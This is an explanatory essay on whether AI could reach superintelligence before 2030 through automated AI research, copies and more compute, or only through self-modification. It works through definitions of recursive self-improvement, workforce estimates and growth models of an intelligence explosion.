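# Can AI reach superintelligence before 2030 by helping with AI research, or must it modify itself?

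## What separates helping with AI research from self-modification?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI makes further improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity would also outdo humans at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

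His argument leaves open how the better machine comes about. An AI could write code, run experiments, obtain more computing power and train new models, as human researchers do. Or it could change the mechanism that does its own thinking. AI companies already give a good deal of research work to AI, so if that kind of help is enough, superintelligence could come from giving it more. If it isn't enough, somebody first has to work out how an AI could redesign itself, which is a much less familiar problem.

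### How developers make and run a model

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights that together determine how it behaves. The layout of units and connections is the model's architecture, and most leading models use one called the transformer. Developers don't set the weights by hand. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, they give the network examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Nothing in the finished weights labels what each one does, so an AI with access to its own weights would have the same difficulty understanding them as its developers do.

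Training begins with pre-training, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the network in post-training. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. After that the weights stay fixed, even during inference, when the finished model runs to answer a question or carry out a task. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), calls such models "frozen-parameter models".

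To do research, a model also needs a scaffold, the ordinary software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold makes the model an agent that can run programs and pursue a goal through many steps.

A lab uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute makes the finished models, experiment compute tests ideas along the way, and inference compute runs the finished models, including any that do research. The same chips can often do all three jobs, so running more AI researchers may leave fewer chips for their experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) want companies to disclose how they split research spending between people, experiments and running AI, because without those figures nobody can estimate well how much progress extra research effort produces. They also distinguish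 hardware advances, which typically take years of manufacturing and construction, from software advances, which a lab can use almost immediately.

Much of the gain from software is in algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of ability. Genewein and colleagues put the improvement at about threefold a year in image recognition since 2012, and cite a recent estimate of about sixfold for modern models. At the slower rate, a result that needs 27 chips this year would need one chip in three years.

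### What counts as superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human. Genewein and colleagues use a slightly lower threshold, matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, and say the first AGI will already be superhuman at many of those tasks.

Superintelligence is an AI, or a group of AIs working together, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Genewein and colleagues set a demanding standard for it. On virtually any problem, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on that problem with 2010 technology, and it would take perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build a superintelligence to do the work for them.

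A group can count as a superintelligence under this definition, so a million cooperating copies of an AI could qualify together even if no single copy did. Excelling in a single field is not enough, so AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, doesn't qualify. Neither would an AI that did AI research better than anyone alive but was mediocre at everything else. An AI that equalled human experts in every field without surpassing them would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

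### Seven routes, and where the line falls

Ordinary research help covers any contribution to AI progress that a human researcher could in principle make. Direct self-modification is much narrower. It means that a running AI uses its understanding of the weights, architecture or code behind its own thinking to change them deliberately, and then continues as the same system. The table lists the routes from least to most direct.

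| What the AI does | What changes | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Obtains more compute | The supply of chips | Research help |
| Runs more copies | The number of identical AIs at work | Research help |
| Alters copies | The weights or settings of a duplicate | Research help |
| Designs a successor | Nothing in the designer; a separate model comes into being | Research help |
| Rewrites its own scaffold | The software around an unchanged model | Research help, narrowly |
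| Changes its own weights | The numbers that determine its behaviour | Research help if it only runs a training procedure; self-modification if it edits them with understanding |
| Redesigns its own thinking | The architecture or method of reasoning of the running system | Self-modification |

An AI that rents more chips or runs a thousand copies of itself does not modify itself, and neither does one that designs better chips. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions that future systems might improve by improving their physical hardware. Human engineers already design chips, so an AI that does this work is also helping with research.

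The distinction is slightly less clear when an AI orders the training of an altered copy of itself, because the copy starts with the same weights as the original. But the original doesn't change, and human researchers routinely fine-tune copies of models. A successor is a separate model. People still use the word "self" for it, probably because companies give a whole series of models one name. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes future versions of its model Claude being "continuously improved by Claude itself", where "Claude" names a line of models and not one running system.

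Scaffold rewriting is harder to classify. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, treats it as self-improvement proper because the agent carries out the change, the change outlasts the task, and the agent's behaviour can shift substantially while the weights stay fixed. But human engineers write scaffolds all the time, and the model inside still runs on the same weights. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives another reason to count scaffold rewriting as research help rather than self-modification. For any fixed set of weights, there is plausibly a performance ceiling that the model can't exceed with any scaffold it could build. Once rewriting stops opening up new kinds of program, improvement levels off at or below that ceiling, and going higher requires changing the weights or architecture. The ceiling is an assumption in the paper's mathematics, and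 nobody knows how high it is. The paper also warns against treating frozen weights as evidence that a system can't improve further.

An AI that changes its own weights may not count as modifying itself, depending on how it does so. It could gather examples, start a training run on its own weights, and replace itself with the altered copy. The training algorithm would choose the new numbers, without the AI needing to understand them any better than a human researcher does. An AI that could read its own weights, find the part that was holding it back, and edit that part would be doing something no training run does. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* gives the example of a model that finds its working memory too small for research and edits that memory directly.

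An AI that understood itself well enough to make such an edit could make it in a copy, switch the copy on and switch itself off. This blurs the distinction, because the AI could be said either to have modified itself or to have built a successor. A commenter under the forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* raises much the same puzzle, and the answer given there is that the difference lies in what the new system inherits. By that test, GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would make a successor, whereas GPT-5 turning into something else would lose none of the information in its weights.

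For forecasting, whether an AI understands how its own thinking works seems to matter more than whether it edits itself or a copy. With that understanding, it could find and fix a fault directly, whereas an AI that can only run training procedures has to try things and see what comes out, as people do now. Lermen thinks current systems have no special insight into their own workings, so he expects their research to look like ordinary human research: curating data, tuning settings, and building better practice environments.

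### Competing definitions of recursive self-improvement

Writers draw the boundary in different places. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects usage from Good to the present, and its early entries tend to describe an AI that edits itself. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist who popularised the term, wrote of a "seed AI" designed for self-understanding and self-modification. The same year, Steve Omohundro described a system that understands its own behaviour and changes itself to improve. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early AI designing "an improved version of itself", which could happen through either self-modification or AI research.

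Lermen distinguishes a narrow sense of self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites the cognitive algorithm it is running on, from a loose sense, in which AI automates AI research. He considers the loose sense a misuse and wants to return to the narrow one, which is the older meaning. The forum post similarly distinguishes "easy" from "hard" self-improvement, but its hard version is stricter than Lermen's narrow sense. The AI must change something other than the values of its weights, and it must keep exactly the same memories and goals. The post suggests that this may be impossible with neural networks. One reply describes the distinction as a continuum, since Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, arguably already writes most of the code used to improve Claude Code.

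Another scheme in online debate has three levels: better scaffolds, faster research, and changes inside the model. Separating out scaffolds is useful because improving them takes few resources and progress is already visible. But scaffold work needs ideas, compute and testing time just as other research does, so the boundary between the first two levels is weak. The boundary between those levels and changes inside the model is sound.

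*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a different kind of test from Yudkowsky, based on whether an improvement expands the system's capacity to improve or only its performance at some task. Making a model better at designing experiments would pass, while making it better at translating poetry would fail. The result doesn't depend on a change's row in the table, because a successor can pass and a self-edit can fail.

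Some authors deliberately draw no line between the two. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "very inclusively". It applies whether humans do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether an AI improves its own files or builds an entirely new system. Genewein and colleagues say that the "self" is purely structural, meaning only that the process feeds back into itself. They sort the loops by what improves, which may be the code and designs, the stock of reusable data, or the division of labour among many agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise reads Good as describing a technological feedback process that can involve AI agents, people, automated evaluators and data centres together.

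That breadth is useful for modeling growth, because the equations for a feedback loop use the size of each gain and the time between gains, and are the same whether an AI edits itself or trains its replacement. But the equations can't show whether self-editing is necessary, and answering that question requires distinguishing between the two.

The news media have also used the term more loosely. In May 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, a phrase from Anthropic's research agenda. In June Anthropic reserved the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and added that this hadn't happened yet. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, found that some people used the term for any feedback, others for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential,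 and others for full autonomy. They gave up on it as a technical term and instead ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute.

### Partial help and full automation

An AI that "merely helps" with research could be fixing bugs for a human team or running the whole laboratory. Both are ordinary research help, because human researchers could in principle do all of the work, but they could have enormously different effects on the pace of progress.

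Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows why. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly, and people do the remaining tenth at their old speed. The whole project then goes ten times faster, and a smarter AI can't speed it up further unless it takes over some of the people's share. Anthropic reports that a mild case of this happened when AI wrote more of the company's code and human review became a bottleneck. Under full automation, where AI does all the research work, that limit goes away, but others remain, such as the time and compute that experiments take.

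Ajeya Cotra's milestones, which Cunningham includes in his survey, describe stages between helping with AI research and fully automating it, based on what would happen if the humans or the AIs were removed. At "adequacy", AI could just barely keep research going without humans. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the humans would. At "supremacy", the closest match to full automation, research would go faster without the humans. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden use a stricter threshold in their model of an intelligence explosion. Their threshold is AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

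None of this requires an AI to modify itself. A fully automated laboratory could build successive generations of AI even if its AIs had no more knowledge of their own weights than today's models have. Heavy use of AI does not prove that such a laboratory is close. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks anyone who claims that a research loop is autonomous to specify how much work humans still do in it, and where.

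### Sufficient, necessary, and the deadline

Research help is sufficient if it can bring about superintelligence without any AI editing its own thinking. Self-modification is necessary if superintelligence can't arise without it. So if help is sufficient, self-modification isn't necessary. But showing that help is insufficient wouldn't by itself show that self-modification is necessary. Automated research might stall for lack of chips or data, and self-modification might not fix that. Superintelligence might also arise with little AI help of any kind, since Genewein and colleagues count simply scaling up models and data as a separate pathway.

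Helping with AI research could also lead to self-modification. Lermen thinks automated researchers may eventually discover architectures that are easier to interpret, and an AI built that way might then be able to redesign itself. If it reached superintelligence by doing so, self-modification would have contributed, but that alone wouldn't show that it was necessary.

The deadline makes both questions harder, because self-modification could be unnecessary in the long run and still be the only method fast enough to meet it. "Before 2030" means by 31 December 2029, a little over three years from early December 2026. The system must exist by then, but it need not have been released. Forecasts often use looser terms. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's prediction that AI will be at least as good as the best human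 experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Matching the best experts is a lower bar than far exceeding them, and "by 2030" could include 2030 itself, which would add about a third to the time available.

Three years is not long compared with the time it takes to make a model. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time between one improved AI and the next one it helps to make. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can currently take three months or more, so about a dozen three-month runs would fit end to end before 2030. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios that an AI will more likely than not fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. If full automation came that late, only about four such runs would fit before 2030. Labs may be able to shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear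 how far that can go.

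## What can an AI gain from more compute, more copies and altered copies?

Each human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, and much of what they know is lost when they retire. Running another copy of a finished AI model takes only more chips. An AI that merely matched a skilled researcher could therefore speed up research a great deal, even if nobody improved its design.

### Copying, speed and shared experience

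Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of a digital researcher that grow as computers improve. A lab can copy it exactly, including its memory as well as its weights. If an agent spends a week learning how a large program works, the lab can start a thousand copies that already know what it learned, then pause and restart them as needed. Extra compute can also make a single copy think faster or let it follow many lines of thought at once. Today's models can already read several books in seconds.

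Copies could also pool what they learn. Training computes small corrections to a model's weights, and copies with the same weights could average their corrections so that each learns from the others' work. Models whose weights stay fixed after training can't do this while they work, but they can share code, experiment logs and notes. Genewein and colleagues add that a record of someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn from, because it may not show what caused the outcome.

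### The estimate of 20 million researchers

In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers a single company could run. They count in tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, or 10 trillion. On a test of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens, or half a million, in attempts lasting up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues treat that as one researcher's working day:

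10¹³ tokens a day ÷ 5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That comes to 20 million. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the tokens per researcher-day, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

The method comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In October 2025 it estimated OpenAI's potential digital workforce at 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about how many tokens equal a given amount of human work. A person thinking at about 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which implies that OpenAI could run 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which implies between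 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the brain's computing power gives about 100,000 workers.

Chan and colleagues explicitly assume that expert-level AI exists and costs about as much to run as today's systems. Two other assumptions are less obvious. The half-million tokens are what the models wrote during their attempts, whether or not the result was worth a day of an expert's time. The 10 trillion tokens are OpenAI's entire capacity, including what now serves customers, so a lab that used all of it for research would have none left for them.

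Hard research may also need far more tokens than a test task. Genewein and colleagues mention results that AI has so far reached only by using a great deal of compute, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The table keeps OpenAI's capacity fixed and varies the number of tokens in a researcher-day.

| Tokens per researcher-day | Researchers from 10¹³ tokens a day |
|---|---|
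| 50,000 | 200 million |
| 500,000 (central estimate) | 20 million |
| 5 million | 2 million |
| 500 million | 20,000 |
| 5 billion | 2,000 |

In the last row the AI workforce is no bigger than the human one that leading companies already have. A larger model would also shrink the AI workforce, since it needs more computing for each token. But the central estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands before the AI workforce became too small to matter, and running costs are falling fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, an expert-level AI that cost a hundred times as much to run as today's systems would fall to their current cost in under two years. Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious rate of fourfold a year for the underlying compute, at which the same fall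 would take about three years and four months, longer than the time left before 2030.

The same token budget could in principle run 20 million copies at human speed or 200,000 copies at a hundred times human speed, though chips usually generate fewer tokens in total when each copy has to run very fast. The choice matters because some research problems depend much more on how fast each copy works than on how many copies there are.

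### Why a thousand copies don't do a thousand times the work

A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have still discovered only one. Trammell's paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* starts from this difference, and he sets out its argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Extra researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time and combine the results.

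Some steps also have to wait for others. Trammell imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they'd have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. AI research has the same problem, since a training run consists partly of calculations that need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or better methods. A lab also can't avoid the sequence by trying every possible setting of a model's weights at once. A model with 10 trillion weights, each limited to two possible values, would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe.

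A million AI researchers also need to coordinate their plans so they don't overlap, and to learn from each other's results. Copies should find some of this easier than people do, because they start with the same knowledge and don't need years of education. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would remove layers of management. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but he doesn't expect the limit on that number to disappear.

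Trammell calls whatever raises that limit "parallelization technology". It includes accurate simulators, which let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of agents. Standard growth models leave it out and assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are already. In Trammell's model, the standard result still holds under full automation only if parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows. If it falls somewhat behind, progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly. If it falls further behind, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

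Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these is closest to the truth. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it, to find the group size beyond which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Without such results, nobody can estimate how fast 20 million researchers would make progress.

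While people still do part of the research, there is a firmer limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most that a lab could achieve with unlimited AI compute:

maximum research capacity = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the amount of human labour, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. With σ close to 0, extra work on those tasks can barely make up for a shortage of work on the rest, and the lab can achieve at most ten times what its people would achieve alone, as under Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.5, the maximum is a hundred times. Both gains are big, but past a certain point running more copies adds almost nothing to them.

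Even if people don't slow the work down, more copies may not make up for a lack of ability. Chan and colleagues accept that an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. One participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that most research ideas are mediocre and a minority are highly impactful. Two participants thought AI would have little trouble producing ideas but more trouble telling the good ones from the bad. If they are right, adding copies with poor judgement would mostly produce more ideas for somebody to check.

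*Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that compares research to picking apples. An agent picks all the apples up to a certain height, including some that people had missed. Copies of an agent all have the same reach, so adding more would clear the lower branches sooner but achieve very little after that. A better agent would reach higher. Chan and colleagues point out that if ability matters this much, improving the AI would add more to research than a simple count of workers suggests.

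### Altered copies

Copies could avoid some of this duplication if they differed more from one another. Trammell says that even if every copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, they would share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

A lab can train copies of an AI differently, for example by fine-tuning one on chip design and another on finding errors in experiments. It could then run thousands of whichever specialist it needs and switch them off afterwards. People gained a great deal from dividing up their work. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein couldn't have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food, and they think digital specialists could go through many lifetimes of simulated or replayed experience in a short time.

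So far there is little evidence that AIs benefit from specialising. In today's groups of agents, specialisation often amounts to giving one general model different instructions, and Genewein and colleagues think the gains often come from working in parallel. They consider it an open question how much more near-identical models can achieve together than separately. Trammell is more optimistic. He expects AI teams eventually to think in more varied ways than human teams, because neural networks are much easier to reshape than brains. But corrections would be harder to average across copies with very different weights, so a lab might have to choose between varied copies and copies that can easily share what they learn.

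### Earning money for chips and designing better ones

A lab can also enlarge its AI workforce by getting more compute, which AI already helps pay for by earning money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes in its models a loop in which better AI raises economic output, the higher output pays for more compute, and the added compute makes AI better.

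Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Both companies pay for this growth with investors' money as well as revenue. Epoch AI notes that the top labs have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. Once they hold a much larger share of the world's chips, which could happen within a few years, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the industry can make.

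A few big technology companies are doing much of the building. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analysts TrendForce that investment by nine cloud companies, including four Chinese ones, will more than double to $957 billion in 2026, then grow by 60% to over $1.5 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending by five of the largest American companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic nevertheless found that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

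AI also helps design chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip arranges components on new chips, and its coding agent AlphaEvolve has found improvements to chip circuits. In the long run this could become a strong feedback loop, especially if AI also speeds up the robotics needed to automate chip production, which Chan and colleagues consider possible. But a better design adds no computing power until a factory makes the chips, and so far money has mattered more than design. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year.

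### How much compute can arrive before 2030

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, quarterly sales would be about 16 times as large in three years. If the compute available for AI researchers grew as much, the workforce of 20 million would become about 300 million, even without better software. Capacity for running agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips, could grow faster still. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

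These extrapolations assume that builders can keep up. Data centres are the quickest part to build. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, so companies could start new ones as late as the end of 2027 and still have them running before 2030. Epoch AI reports that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record power capacity about every ten. In one sign of strain, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald.

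Chip factories take longer to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. At that pace, a factory started today would open in about the middle of 2030, so most of the chips for this decade will have to come from factories already running or under construction. Power stations and grid connections can also take years, and Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and economic growth as possible limits on compute.

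Compute may well grow more than tenfold before 2030, but little of that growth would come from AI-designed hardware, because an AI that became very good at designing factories in 2028 would probably have too little time to build one. AI can contribute sooner by earning money and getting more work out of existing chips.

### Could a society of copies count as a superintelligence?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. More chips and more copies lead most naturally to the speed and collective forms, while the quality form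 seems to need a better model.

Genewein and colleagues are inclined to think that more compute and more copies could be enough for superintelligence. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, wouldn't together be superintelligent.

Their own standard requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of experts who have ten years. As a rough check, 30,000 experts working 250 days a year would put in 75 million researcher-days over ten years. A workforce of 20 million would match that in about four days. The system would have about a year under the standard, so the amount of labour is not an obstacle.

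The order of the work might limit what the copies can do. If the experts needed ten years because each step depended on the one before, the copies would have to get through the same steps about ten times as fast. Running faster would speed up their thinking, but it wouldn't make cells grow faster or shorten a clinical trial. The human experts can also call on the best person in the world for the problem. If that person would see something that an ordinary expert never would, 20 million ordinary experts might miss it too. And copies trained mainly to do AI research could fall short in law or biology.

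A large society of expert-level copies would probably meet the standard on problems that divide easily and have easily checked answers, such as finding faults in a huge body of software. It is much less likely to do so on virtually every problem unless its members are also fast, varied and very good individually. But Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. Similarly, a society of copies that was not superintelligent could work on building a better model, then run thousands or millions of copies of it.

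## Can automated AI research speed itself up without any AI editing itself?

A laboratory staffed entirely by AIs could use each improvement it found to enlarge its own workforce. If the AIs worked out how to run a model on half the computing power, the same chips could run twice as many researchers. But the easiest improvements tend to come first, so each new one would probably take more work than the last. Research would speed up only if the workforce grew faster than the problems got harder.

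### The standard growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the usual equation for this in 1995, to describe how an economy's stock of ideas grows. Chan and colleagues use the following version, which leaves out limits on compute and data:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. One measure of A is algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure A rose 700-fold.

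The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Below 1, the gain is smaller because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The other exponent, β, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where it has taken more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

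In those fields the extra researchers have to come from outside, through a growing population or a bigger budget. Under full automation, better software supplies them. If a copy of the AI needs half as much compute, the lab can run twice as many copies, so E = kA, where k depends on how many chips the lab has. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

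and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

When A doubles, the doubled workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. If λ is bigger than β, each doubling therefore comes sooner than the one before. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. Research speeds up when r is above 1, keeps a steady pace when r is exactly 1, and slows down when r is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which also has to exceed 1 for research to speed up.)

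This derivation doesn't require an AI to edit its own thinking. A measures the best methods the lab knows, and E counts the AI researchers it can run. The loop would still work if each of them kept the same weights from the end of its training until a successor replaced it. Self-modification might make the loop faster. If an AI that understood its own workings could find improvements that ordinary experiments would miss, the difficulty of finding new ideas would grow more slowly, and β would be smaller.

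The assumption that E grows in proportion to A is more doubtful. It follows from simple arithmetic when software makes AI cheaper to run. But when software makes AI cheaper to train, the lab can use the saving to train a more capable model, and the modeller must then judge how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that growth is still proportional, but call the assumption "potentially questionable". Ord thinks the model describes a "labour explosion", in which AI gets cheaper and more numerous without necessarily getting smarter. He sees it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

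### Ten times faster in 17 months

To estimate how fast the loop might run, Chan and colleagues take values for the exponents from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The averages over three areas of AI research are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The exponents differ by 0.39, and 2^0.39 is about 1.31, so research goes about 31% faster after each doubling of A. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency.

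| Doublings of A | Total gain | Months since full automation | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 8-fold | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 32-fold | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 128-fold | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 512-fold | 17.2 | 11 times |

After about 17 months, research would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's work at today's pace would take about five weeks. Most of the acceleration would come late. In the first 12 months, A would rise about 13-fold, compared with about sixfold at a steady pace.

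At today's pace, nine doublings would take about 40 months, so the loop would save a little under two years. That overstates the gain in one respect, because recent AI progress has come from more compute as well as better software. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A 512-fold gain in software over the loop's 17 months would equal about 22 months of the recent combined trend if compute stopped growing, or about 30 months if compute kept growing at its usual rate. The latter would be fast progress, but the ten-times-faster research would only just have begun.

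The formula soon becomes unbelievable. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76) months, or about 19. The twentieth doubling would take less than a day. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes this part of the curve describes anything real, and he shows that a loop can't reach infinity if each round takes some minimum time. The formula may start to fail well before month 19, because the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, less than a three-month training run.

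The example also starts from today's pace of research, which leaves out the jump in labour at the moment of automation. If a company with thousands of researchers could run millions of equally good AI ones, its research labour would rise a thousandfold or more almost at once. With λ = 1.40, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research about 16,000 times as fast, and the first doubling would take about 12 minutes. No lab could run a serious experiment in that time, so λ must be far below 1.40 for increases of that size.

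Setting λ at 1.40 is a strong assumption even for small increases in the number of researchers. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each new researcher made all the others more productive. Jones's model normally keeps λ at 1 or below. Ho and Whitfill describe exponents above 1 as unrealistic. They say there is too little data to estimate λ and β separately, but hope that the ratio of the two is more reliable.

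The timing depends on λ as well as on the ratio r. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, which makes β about 0.72, research takes 23 months to become ten times faster. If λ is 0.7, with the same r, it takes 32 months. So if the estimate of r is reliable but the estimate of λ is not, 17 months is best read as the fast end of the range.

The loop slows down if β stays at 1.01 and λ is cut to 0.70, which makes r about 0.69. Each doubling then takes 24% longer than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 5.6 and the third 6.9. After 17 months A has risen eightfold, and nine doublings take more than nine years. AI keeps improving AI throughout, but the workforce grows too slowly to keep up with the difficulty of the problems.

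### How researchers estimated r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already argued from empirical evidence that r might be above 1, meaning that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill looked at how well the data support this claim in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models.

For each field, they compared an existing estimate of how fast software had improved with growth in the number of research papers, their stand-in for research effort. r is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles, so if quality quadruples, r is 2. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of about 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily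 be below 1 in both.

Counting papers is a rough way to measure effort. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network. That idea drew heavily on computer vision research, which a count of language papers misses. Ho and Whitfill suspect that omissions like this make r look too low, because research outside the leading labs has probably grown more slowly than research inside them. Their measure of output is also rough. They had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume steady progress, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

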